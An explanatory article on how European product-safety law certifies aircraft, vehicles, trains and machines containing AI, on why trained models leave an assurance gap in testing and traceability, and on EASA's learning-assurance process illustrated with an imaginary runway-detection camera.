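# How Europe assures and certifies safety-critical AI outside the AI Act

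## Assurance, certification and conformity assessment in European safety law

European law requires proof of safety before anyone may sell an aircraft, a car, a train, an industrial machine or a medical device. Each kind of product has its own body of law, with different rules on who supplies the proof, who checks it and how much is enough. Nearly all of these laws were developed for hardware and for software whose behaviour people specify in advance. Makers now put AI models into the same products. A camera system that recognises pedestrians, for example, gets its behaviour from training on large numbers of images, not from rules a programmer wrote. Most requirements of the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, do not apply directly to aircraft, vehicles, trains or machines, so the older safety laws still determine what makers of these products have to show.

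### The terms, applied to a braking camera

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It comes in degrees, and engineers can have it or lack it whether or not an official has reviewed the system. Certification is a formal statement by an authority or independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, and it does not come in degrees. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker or a third party shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. Type approval is the form of certification used for road vehicles, in which an authority must approve the design of a vehicle or component before the maker may sell units of it.

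An emergency braking camera sits behind the windscreen, and its software checks the vehicle's path for cars, cyclists and pedestrians and brakes if the driver does not. UN Regulation 152 sets the technical rules for such systems in cars and vans. It belongs to a 1958 treaty on the mutual recognition of vehicle approvals, and EU vehicle law relies on it. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reprints the regulation's text. To have a vehicle type's emergency braking approved, the carmaker submits documents on the system's basic design and delivers a representative car to a technical service, a test laboratory that the national approval authority has designated. The conformity assessment takes place at this laboratory, which drives the car at a soft dummy crossing the road at 5 km/h. At speeds up to 40 km/h the car must not hit the dummy, and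 from 60 km/h it may hit it at no more than 35 km/h.

The laboratory also audits the maker's safety analysis. If everything is in order, the authority certifies the type by issuing a type-approval certificate. Each car of the type then carries a mark, a circle around the letter E with a number for the approving country (6 for Belgium). Buyers also get a "certificate of conformity" with the car. Despite its name, this is the manufacturer's own statement that the car matches the approved type, issued under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the framework law for approving cars, vans, lorries and buses.

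Assurance covers more than any of these documents. The pass marks for emergency braking in UN Regulation 152 apply on a flat, dry road, in light of at least 2,000 lux (roughly an overcast day), without heavy rain or fog, and with one unobstructed pedestrian walking straight across. UN Regulation 152 acknowledges in its introduction that it "cannot cover all the traffic conditions". Outside the listed conditions, the carmaker must show that the system does not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy, but the system does not have to meet the pass marks. A buyer cannot learn from the certificate whether the camera will detect a child running from behind a parked van at dusk. Confidence about that has to come from the carmaker's own tests and analysis and from experience on the road, and it may be low even when the car's certificate is valid.

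### Two routes to the market

In aviation and road transport, a public authority approves the design before the first sale. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues a type certificate for each aircraft design. Member states' own authorities, such as RDW in the Netherlands, approve vehicles. An EU type approval is ordinarily valid throughout the Union, but a national type approval is valid only in the country that grants it. A carmaker can obtain separate approvals for systems and components, such as emergency braking, and use them together to support approval of the whole vehicle. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for complete vehicles and components, which include driver assistance systems.

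RDW contrasts this with the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and the supervisor checks them once they are in use. According to VDA, the German car industry association, Europe's old procedure consisted mainly of tests on prototypes, but the 2018 framework also requires member states to spot-check models already on the market and publish the results.

For machinery and medical devices, by contrast, the maker performs the formal act. It assesses the product against the law's essential requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a short EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. According to ERA's *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*, a glossary entry from the EU's rail agency, the declaration gives the maker's name and address and product details such as brand and serial number, and someone who works for the maker or its representative signs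 it and states their job. Many everyday goods reach the market the same way. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), on the European Commission's non-binding handbook to these rules, lists toys, gas appliances, pressure equipment and drones alongside machinery and medical equipment.

A company can sell a simple machine or a low-risk medical device without an outside review of the technical file. For riskier products, the law requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated after examining its competence. The notified body checks the design, the maker's quality system or both, and issues a certificate. The maker still signs the declaration of conformity and remains responsible for the product. Makers who follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, are legally presumed to meet the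 requirements it covers.

Suppose the camera's supplier also sells it for driverless warehouse trucks. Such a truck is a machine, not a road vehicle, so no approval authority tests it against a dummy and it carries no E mark. Its maker assesses the risks, with or without a notified body, and declares conformity.

An approval authority sees the evidence before the first sale and can refuse approval, whereas the market surveillance authorities that police CE-marked goods often see a maker's file only if they ask for it later. That is tolerable where engineers broadly agree on what a sound file contains. Where they do not yet agree, a maker that does not use a notified body decides alone what the file should contain.

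Rail combines the two routes. *WP6 State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, a report by Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa for a French research project on autonomous mobility, describes directives that set essential requirements and standards that support them, much as for CE-marked goods. But a train also needs an authorisation before it enters service. To obtain it, the applicant submits proof of safety to the rail agency, including proof that the components work safely together.

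### How the AI Act divides the product laws

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. From 2 August 2028, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among others) apply directly to products under Section A of the annex, alongside the sector law. They reach products under Section B only when the Commission writes corresponding requirements into the sector's rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, little more than the classification rule, an article on real-world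 testing and the closing articles apply to Section B products, and most of those closing articles amend the sector laws. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's consolidated *Annex I*, Section A covers toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Section B covers civil aviation security, two- and three-wheeled vehicles, farm and forestry vehicles, marine equipment, rail, motor vehicles, civil aviation and, since the July amendment, machinery. The braking camera therefore falls under Section B in both the car and the warehouse truck. The civil aviation entry names only unmanned aircraft, but the Commission must also take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components elsewhere in aviation.

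### How engineers assure conventional software

The engineering is much the same despite the legal differences. It concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly.

The work starts with hazard analysis. Engineers list what the system does and ask what could happen if each function failed, came too late or acted when it should not. For the braking camera, two obvious hazards are that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, or that it brakes hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. Engineers then link the hazards to the system's parts. In a fault tree, they start with the unwanted event and work down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start with a single part and work out the consequences of each way it can fail.

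Each hazard's rating determines an integrity level, which sets how strictly the function must be developed. In cars, the rating combines the severity of the likely injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how well the people involved could still control it. Unwanted hard braking on a motorway rates badly on all three factors. Failure to brake automatically tends to get a lower level because the driver can still press the pedal. The scales developed separately, and A is the strictest grade in aviation but the mildest in cars.

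| Field | Main standards | Levels, mildest to strictest | What fixes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ARP4754, DO-178C | Design assurance level (DAL) E to A | Worst effect of a failure, from none to loss of the aircraft |
| General industry | IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 4 | How far the function must reduce the risk |
| Rail | EN 50126, EN 50128, EN 50129 | SIL 1 to 4, with a level 0 for software | Tolerable rate of dangerous failures |
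| Cars | ISO 26262 | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |

Some levels have a tolerable failure rate. In the rail figures that Hussain and colleagues give, this is less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for SIL 1 and less than one in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous running, for SIL 4. Nobody can demonstrate the SIL 4 rate by testing before sale. Software also does not wear out as a relay does, but fails whenever it receives inputs that expose a fault. For software, the level therefore prescribes methods. EN 50128, the rail software standard, recommends static analysis (examining the code without running it) even at level 0 and highly recommends it from SIL 1. It highly recommends dynamic analysis, which examines the program as it runs, only from SIL 3. Stricter methods are meant to leave fewer mistakes.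 Long experience makes that plausible, but the failure rate cannot be calculated from the list of methods.

Traceability is central to these methods. From each hazard, engineers derive numbered safety requirements for the vehicle, then for the braking system, then for its software. For example, a software requirement might be to demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² (the minimum in UN Regulation 152) when a collision is imminent and the driver has not overridden the system. Programmers link each piece of code to the requirement it implements. Reviewers follow the links in both directions to find functions that are missing because a requirement has no code, and code that no requirement calls for, which the team has to justify or remove.

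Testers work from the requirements too, and link each test to the requirement it checks. They then measure how much of the code the tests have run, because code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a dead branch. How thorough the tests must be depends on the level. At DAL A, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires tests showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself; ISO 26262 highly recommends the same measure at ASIL D. If the software brakes only when an object is in the path, impact is less than 1.5 seconds away and the driver is not overriding, testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough: the one in which all three conditions hold and the three in which only one fails.

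Outside assessors mostly inspect this work and repeat little of it. In the text that the Australian Government reprints, the technical service must inspect the hazard analysis, the fault tree or its equivalent, and the maker's validation plans and results. The maker outlines the software's architecture and identifies the design methods and tools, but need not hand over the source code. The technical service then tests a selection of functions and simulates a fault in at least one unit, though not in several at once. The approval therefore relies heavily on the maker's own analysis, which presupposes that engineers can specify in advance what the software should do.

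## Why trained models leave an assurance gap

Engineers train a model to recognise pedestrians by collecting and labelling images, then running an optimisation procedure that adjusts millions of numbers, the model's weights, until its answers match the labels. They do not write down how the model should treat each image. The maker can show an assessor test scores, a description of the data and a record of the training, but not the chain from hazard to requirement to line of code on which the approval of conventional software depends. The assurance gap is the difference between the evidence traditionally required for safety approval and what a maker can produce for a trained model.

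One could suspect that this is only a matter of unfamiliar paperwork. The argument that it goes deeper has four premises:

1. The failure rates demanded of safety-critical systems are too low to show by testing, so approval relies on a disciplined development process.
2. That process assumes complete requirements, traced to every part of the software.
3. A trained model's behaviour comes from data, so its requirements are incomplete and nobody can trace them to its parts.
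4. Testing cannot make up the difference.

Every one of these premises is open to objection, and some of the objections narrow the gap a good deal.

### Failure rates too low to test

The best-known target comes from civil aviation, which tolerates less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The target is not excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

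*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a simple model to work out how long a test must run to demonstrate a given level of reliability. The model assumes that a program always gives the same result for a given input, right or wrong, and that only the arrival of inputs is random. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, then failures occur at a constant rate λ = Kp. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).

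Suppose now that a system has run for t hours and has not failed. A system with a true failure rate of λ could have done the same by luck, with probability e^(−λt). Testers who want to hold the chance of such luck down to α must keep going until e^(−λt) = α, which gives

t = −ln(α) / λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand vehicles running day and night would need about 34 years. By the same formula, the lowest failure rate that a failure-free test can support at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of hours tested. A million failure-free hours can therefore support a claim of at most three failures per million hours.

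Butler and Finelli's own figure is larger because they allowed a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight and calculated the average wait to see one failure. That wait is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years with one test specimen and 114 years with 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. Even odds on a billion more hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

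The formula makes test results look stronger than they are, because its assumptions are hard to satisfy. The failure rate must be constant, and test inputs must resemble those of real use in kind and frequency. Testers must recognise every failure when it happens, and they must not change the software during testing, because a repair produces a different program.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation industry's software standard therefore set no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that no available method of estimating them deserved enough confidence. They concluded that authorities require a very low failure probability, cannot prove that anyone has achieved it, and use some other, insufficient method instead. Aircraft makers still allocate numerical failure budgets only to hardware, according to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*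 (Pai, 2025). The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4. But its accompanying guidance acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Hardly anyone has checked how well the process works, which is the weak point of this arrangement. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found little hard evidence that the prescribed practices improve the chances of an ultra-reliable system. Users of IEC 61508 had not even agreed on what a maker may claim for a system after following the practices for a given SIL. A good track record adds less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, an observer who began with no opinion about it should put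 the probability of success in the next project at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system falls short. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

This objection narrows the gap by suggesting that conventional software meets a lower standard than assumed, but it adds no confidence in trained models. Nobody can say how much lower that standard is, because nobody has measured how effective the process is. A disciplined process does at least catch mistakes that a reviewer can point to, such as a requirement that no code implements.

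### What the process takes for granted

A reviewer can find a missing function only if somebody wrote down that the function should exist. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and can verify each refinement against its specification, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), and aerospace makes the same assumption. This lets a finite amount of checking cover an unlimited number of situations. For example, the three-condition rule for when the camera's software brakes applies to every road and every speed. A reviewer can read the few lines of code that implement the rule and satisfy herself that they do so in every case. Tests then catch mistakes in her reasoning and are not the only evidence that the code is correct.

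Conventional requirements are incomplete too. UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking, explicitly leaves many traffic conditions uncovered. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) concede that matching the specification to what people want is a problem for every complex system, and that engineers have long handled it with reviews and field tests. Even a mathematical proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. The specification may still be wrong about the world, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993.

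The objection is right about the first stage of development, where people turn intentions into requirements. At that stage, trained models and conventional programs differ only in degree. The objection is much weaker for later stages. Even when a conventional program's requirements are incomplete, its engineers can show that the code meets those requirements and contains nothing they don't call for. When an accident exposes a bad requirement, the engineers can find the code that implements it.

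### Behaviour that comes from data

Perception tasks are the hardest to specify in written requirements. People can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian" with rules, and need examples for the rest. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* identifies this as one reason engineers use machine learning. But the examples do not replace a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set covers only the cases in it. It is unclear how anyone could establish from the training set alone that the model always avoids a given hazard.

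Burton and colleagues call the underlying problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is often implicit and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They trace it to three causes: the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system is complex and hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to rest on human judgement. City driving involves all three. A driver who finds an obstacle in her lane may cross a solid line to get round it, although traffic law forbids this. A car that stuck to the rule and stopped might surprise the driver behind and cause a collision. People intend an automated car to handle this sensibly, but it is hard to specify what "sensibly" means.

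The semantic gap also appears in medicine. Burton and colleagues examined AI Clinician, a system that advises intensive-care doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The intention was to treat and cure the patient, but the specification was to choose actions likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states. The system distinguishes 750 states using 48 recorded variables. It does not use the patient's history or anything a doctor sees but does not enter, so it may recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

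Engineers who use machine learning don't have to write a full specification, because a model can learn what nobody managed to specify. According to Burton and colleagues, the difficulty moves to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the intention, and that behaviour can be erratic. In their example, a model gives a probability of 83% that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

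Engineers write requirements for trained models, and good ones are quite precise. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns "identify a pedestrian" into a requirement that the box a model draws around a pedestrian in an image be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A tester can check this on any image in which someone has already marked the pedestrian, but the requirement does not define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

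For models that learn to act by trial and error, the requirements are even further from the implementation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep the probability of a collision within a set limit. These requirements cover whole journeys because it is hard to say which single action is safe in which situation. A tester can measure whether the vehicle meets such requirements, but a programmer could not implement them directly, and a reviewer could not identify the weights that fulfil them.

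*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes an EASA report on neural networks in which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Test coverage measures lose their purpose for the same reason. The AI Monitor's opinion essay *The August Problem* says that the condition coverage DO-178C requires at its strictest level is meaningless for a neural network because it has no decision logic to cover. The program that runs the network can still score very well on coverage, since every image passes through much the same multiplications. A handful of images may exercise nearly all of the code while revealing almost nothing about what the model has learned.

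Many established software safety methods still apply to trained models. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that Salay and colleagues reviewed the methods used in the car industry and found that about 40% do not apply to machine learning. But those are the methods that connect requirements to behaviour, and at least one regulator has concluded that existing rules are not enough. The *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) based on EASA's framework, finds the current certification specifications for smaller aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning systems.

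Small networks are the best counterexample to the claim that trained models leave an assurance gap. If a network has only a few numerical inputs and engineers can state the requirement as a formula, formal verification (a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range) can restore the link between requirement and implementation. This can come close to closing the gap for a small controller, though Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that proofs in general can contain errors and that they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Formal verification leaves most of the gap open for perception. To prove that a camera-based model never misses a pedestrian, engineers would need a formula for what counts as a pedestrian, and they trained a model because they had no such formula.

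### Where testing runs out

Without complete requirements or a trace from them to the software, the maker depends much more heavily on how the model performs in tests. A typical pedestrian or sign detector computes a fixed function once trained. As Pai explains, such a model always gives the same response to the same input, so its errors are systematic, like ordinary software faults. Zietsman attributes the difficulty to AI being non-deterministic, which is true of models that pick their output partly at random, as language models often do, but not of these detectors. Their inputs still vary by chance, as in Butler and Finelli's model, so the arithmetic for conventional programs applies unchanged, and showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours.

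The formula's assumptions, however, are harder to defend. Test inputs must resemble real use, yet Burton and colleagues expect city traffic to change as new kinds of transport appear and people adapt to automated vehicles. A test that was representative when the car went on sale may stop being representative. Testers must also recognise every failure, which for a camera means establishing what was really in front of it.

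Repairs to a trained model are also hard to assure. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even in conventional software, a bad fix could do unlimited harm, and that high confidence in a fix could come only from running the repaired program for a long time. Engineers working on conventional software can at least use traceability records to see which functions an edit affects. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so a model that gets better at recognising cyclists may get worse at recognising wheelchairs.

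Butler and Finelli examined whether makers could extrapolate from the rate at which a system improves. They used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as testers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

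Simulation helps more. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment, and about how to tell right answers from wrong ones, limit what the results can support. A camera-based system would also need evidence that simulated images cause the same errors as real ones.

In some cases testing is enough. Pai analyses a model that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if it is approaching a restricted area. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a tolerable rate of one in 1,000 flight hours. The safety analysis divides this rate among the system's parts, which allows the model to miss signs on 2 in 10,000 flights. By the three-divided-by-exposure shortcut, it would take 15,000 flights without such a failure to show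 that the model meets this limit, which is laborious but possible. The size of the gap thus depends on how much harm a failure can do. In line with this, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA said it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be.

Butler and Finelli noted that systems are also easier to assure through testing if they act rarely and each test is quick. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their extreme target needs only 1.3 years of testing. That testing requires roughly 400 million inputs, each with a known correct answer. A model that reads a few medical scans a day acts rarely, but no hospital has 400 million expertly labelled scans of the relevant kind.

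Makers might also need less testing if they could draw on other evidence. In Bayesian terms, an observer who already has good reason to trust a system needs fewer failure-free hours to become confident, but the initial trust may have to be very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure must in effect believe that before testing. For a trained model, such a belief would have to come from the record of similar models or of the process that produced them. Even conventional software has no accepted measure of similarity, so prior evidence narrows the gap only slightly.

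Adding a backup can support a stronger reliability claim. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million demands, and about 30,000 failure-free trials of each would be enough to support that claim. The calculation depends on independence, which even separately developed systems may lack. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are hard, so an input that causes one version to fail is likely to cause others to fail. Two models trained on similar images may have the same problem.

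A simple conventional device that works on a different principle is a better backup for a trained model, although its independence also needs an argument. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, never allowed a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which in practice led designers to add separate protection. Adding such protection to a trained model narrows the assurance gap more than anything else, because developers no longer have to show that the model alone has an extremely low failure rate. According to Burton and colleagues, it also adds components, raises costs and often limits what the system can do. The backup must also be able to recognise the danger. If only the trained model can tell a pedestrian about to step off the kerb from one who is waiting, no simple device can take over that judgement, and the gap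 stays as wide.

There is therefore no single failure rate at which assurance becomes impossible. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that it set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The failure rate a maker can justify claiming depends on the system, the evidence available about it and what engineers know about similar systems.

### Explainability, cybersecurity and liability

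EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers learning assurance, explainability and information security under separate headings. This separates the assurance gap from some of the other complaints about AI that people often confuse with it.

A model lacks explainability when people cannot understand how it arrives at its results. An explanation can help engineers find a fault, such as a model recognising pedestrians by the pavement beneath them, but it does not show how often the model fails. A model with fifty readable rules might still miss one child in a hundred. If an opaque model had run for billions of representative hours without failure, there would be little reason to worry about its failure rate.

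Cybersecurity differs because an attacker chooses the inputs. The test formula applies only when inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use, where one that makes the model fail may occur once in a billion hours. Someone who wants the car to crash will look for that input and present it. Strong evidence about ordinary use therefore does not show that the system can withstand an attack. Conventional software can also have security holes, even when it is fully traced.

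Burton and colleagues distinguish the semantic gap from two others that concern what happens after an accident. A responsibility gap exists if nobody controlled or understood the system's behaviour well enough to deserve moral blame. A liability gap exists if injured people must bear their own losses. All three gaps arise from complexity and delegated decisions, but they need different remedies. A law that made the manufacturer pay for every injury would close the liability gap without producing any evidence that the car was safe.

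## Learning assurance: the aviation regulator's process for trained models

EASA expects an aircraft maker to control the data and training that produce a neural network's weights, and the verification used to check them. It does not expect the maker to trace a requirement to the weights themselves. EASA calls this approach learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an industry comparison of European and American practice by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's senior AI programme manager describing a change from traditional development assurance "towards an assurance on the learning".

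EASA defines learning assurance as all planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The trained part of the system must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and it must generalise well enough and be robust enough. Good records alone therefore do not satisfy the definition, and neither do good test scores on data of unknown origin.

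### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each system and then to code, and the right side runs back up through testing. The V has no step for training a model, so EASA adds a second V for it, which makes a W. The W comes from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based aids for pilots.

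EASA's March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, uses a landing guidance system by Daedalean as one of its worked examples. A simpler, imaginary system is enough to show the steps of learning assurance. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image from a camera in the aircraft's nose. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate whether the aircraft is on the correct approach path and shows the pilot the result.

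The work begins as it does for any other avionics. Engineers assess what happens if the guidance disappears or, worse, if it looks right but is wrong because the network has marked a taxiway instead of the runway. The severity of these failures determines the design assurance level (DAL). Suppose it is DAL C, the middle of aviation's five levels. The engineers then write requirements for the network and the data processing it needs to run, which they treat as one unit that EASA calls the machine learning constituent. One requirement might be that the network places every runway corner within five pixels of its true position in at least 99.5% of images.

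Such a figure holds only under certain conditions, so the engineers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the network is designed to work. The ODD has to list whatever changes an image, including distance, height and angle to the runway, the position of the sun, the contrast of the surface, blur, and dirt on the lens. This is more detail than a pilot may need, for whom "daytime approaches to paved runways in clear weather" may be precise enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports a trial of this step on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, which produced a more detailed ODD than others for the same use.

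In conventional development, programmers write code from detailed requirements. Here the model's behaviour depends mostly on the images it learns from, so the engineers' next step is to write requirements for those images. They state how many they need for each part of the ODD, how accurate the labels must be and which sources are acceptable, and then check the collection against these requirements. Five bands of distance, four of light, three kinds of weather and three runway surfaces already make 180 combinations. A reviewer can count the images for each and find, for example, that there are none of wet concrete at dusk. This provides a form of traceability, but only for the conditions that someone thought to list.

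The engineers divide the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that the developers don't use until the end. EASA wants the sets to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 1,800 in the last minute of an approach, and consecutive images are almost identical. If the engineers shuffled them and put every tenth one in the test set, the network would be tested on near copies of its training images and its score would be misleadingly high. Keeping all images of some airports out of the training data and testing on those gives a more realistic score.

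Labels can also be wrong, and makers increasingly use software to produce them. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, set out a rule for AI tools that fits labelling software. A tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it works correctly, if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output unchecked in a safety-related activity, the maker should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

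Before training starts, the applicant specifies the type of network, the learning algorithm, the settings, the measures of success and the loss function, which is the number that training makes as small as possible. Choosing the measures of success in advance is important because developers who choose one after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the model look good. The choice of loss function is also important. If it averages the error over all images, training may produce a network that is excellent on most images but wildly wrong on a few, and those few errors matter most in a landing aid.

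The applicant also identifies the computers and software libraries it uses for training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has to qualify this environment only if it wants credit for the training process, for example by arguing that the process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and focus on the finished, frozen model.

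Then the developers train the network and record the version of each dataset, the code, the settings and the starting values so that someone else can reproduce it. They also check for high bias and high variance. High bias means the network is too simple for the task and makes the same kinds of mistake throughout. High variance means it fits its training images so closely that different images would have produced a quite different network. Reducing one tends to increase the other, so the applicant has to show that the compromise is acceptable.

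Testers use the test set for the first time during model verification. They measure how accurately the network places the corners, preferably in each part of the ODD as well as overall, because a good average can hide poor results at dusk. They also test its robustness to rain on the lens, slight changes of brightness and a half-hidden runway. EASA also asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, which is a limit on how much worse the model might do on new images than on the data used to build it. If the network fails, the developers go back to the data or the training and then need new test images, because each fix made in response to a test result turns the test set into a kind of training set. EASA oversaw a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting its learning assurance objectives.

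So far the network has run on powerful computers on the ground. The aircraft's computer is smaller and often handles numbers differently, so engineers have to convert the model. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes work on this step at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The team used an existing open-source chip design, the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, which stores inputs, weights and outputs as eight-bit whole numbers. On a scale from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.1234 might become 16/127, or about 0.126. Each change is tiny, but nobody can tell by inspecting a few million of them whether the network's estimate of a runway corner will move by one pixel or twenty.

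The compiler, the program that turns the network into instructions for the chip, is another difficulty. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues found that the existing compiler, TVM, performs so many transformations that engineers struggle to trace them, and they judged it incompatible with avionics rules. They wrote a replacement that leaves an inspectable result after every step, and used it to run LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on simulators of the chip. This recovers the part of traceability that runs from the trained network to the hardware, but engineers still cannot trace requirements into the network itself.

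Conversion can change the model's behaviour, so EASA wants the model verified again on the target hardware. Testers run the test images through the flight computer, compare the corners it finds with those from the original network, and check that the answers arrive in time. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checks on individual software or hardware items cannot establish whether the converted model is faithful to the trained one, so engineers must assess this after integration. The existing software and hardware standards still apply to the program that runs the network. The maker has to analyse which earlier results still hold if it later changes the computer.

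In the last step specific to learning, people who did not do the work review how the team managed the data and the training. EASA puts this review near the end of the W because it only becomes clear whether the data was adequate once the model works on the aircraft's own hardware, though reviewers can start earlier. Development of the camera then returns to the conventional process, with tests of the complete system against its original requirements.

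A reviewer of the finished file can trace the hazard to the ODD, the ODD to the images, the images to one version of the network, and that version to the onboard computer. The reviewer cannot tell from this chain why the network's weights put the corners in the right place, and so depends on the test results.

### AI levels and what they change

Two scales determine how much of this an applicant must do. The DAL depends on how much harm a failure can cause, and the AI level depends on how the system shares work and authority with its user. EASA distinguishes AI Levels 0 to 3, and Halldale gives the subdivisions. The right-hand column applies them to the imaginary camera.

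| Level | Role of the AI | What the runway camera might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sort images from past flights |
| 1A | Augments what a person perceives or knows | Outline the runway on the display |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Advise the pilot to abandon the landing |
| 2A | Cooperates: acts automatically under human oversight | Hold the approach path while the pilot watches |
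| 2B | Collaborates: works out a shared task with the person | Discuss another runway with the pilot, then fly the new approach |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Land the aircraft under remote supervision |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Land the aircraft alone |

A system with a low AI level can still be dangerous. A pilot who follows a false outline in poor visibility may be in as much danger as one whose autopilot follows it. EASA therefore also restricts the DAL. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no machine learning in items at DAL A or B. It will also accept only models trained offline, before the system enters service, by supervised learning from labelled examples. A maker cannot claim a lower DAL for a network merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

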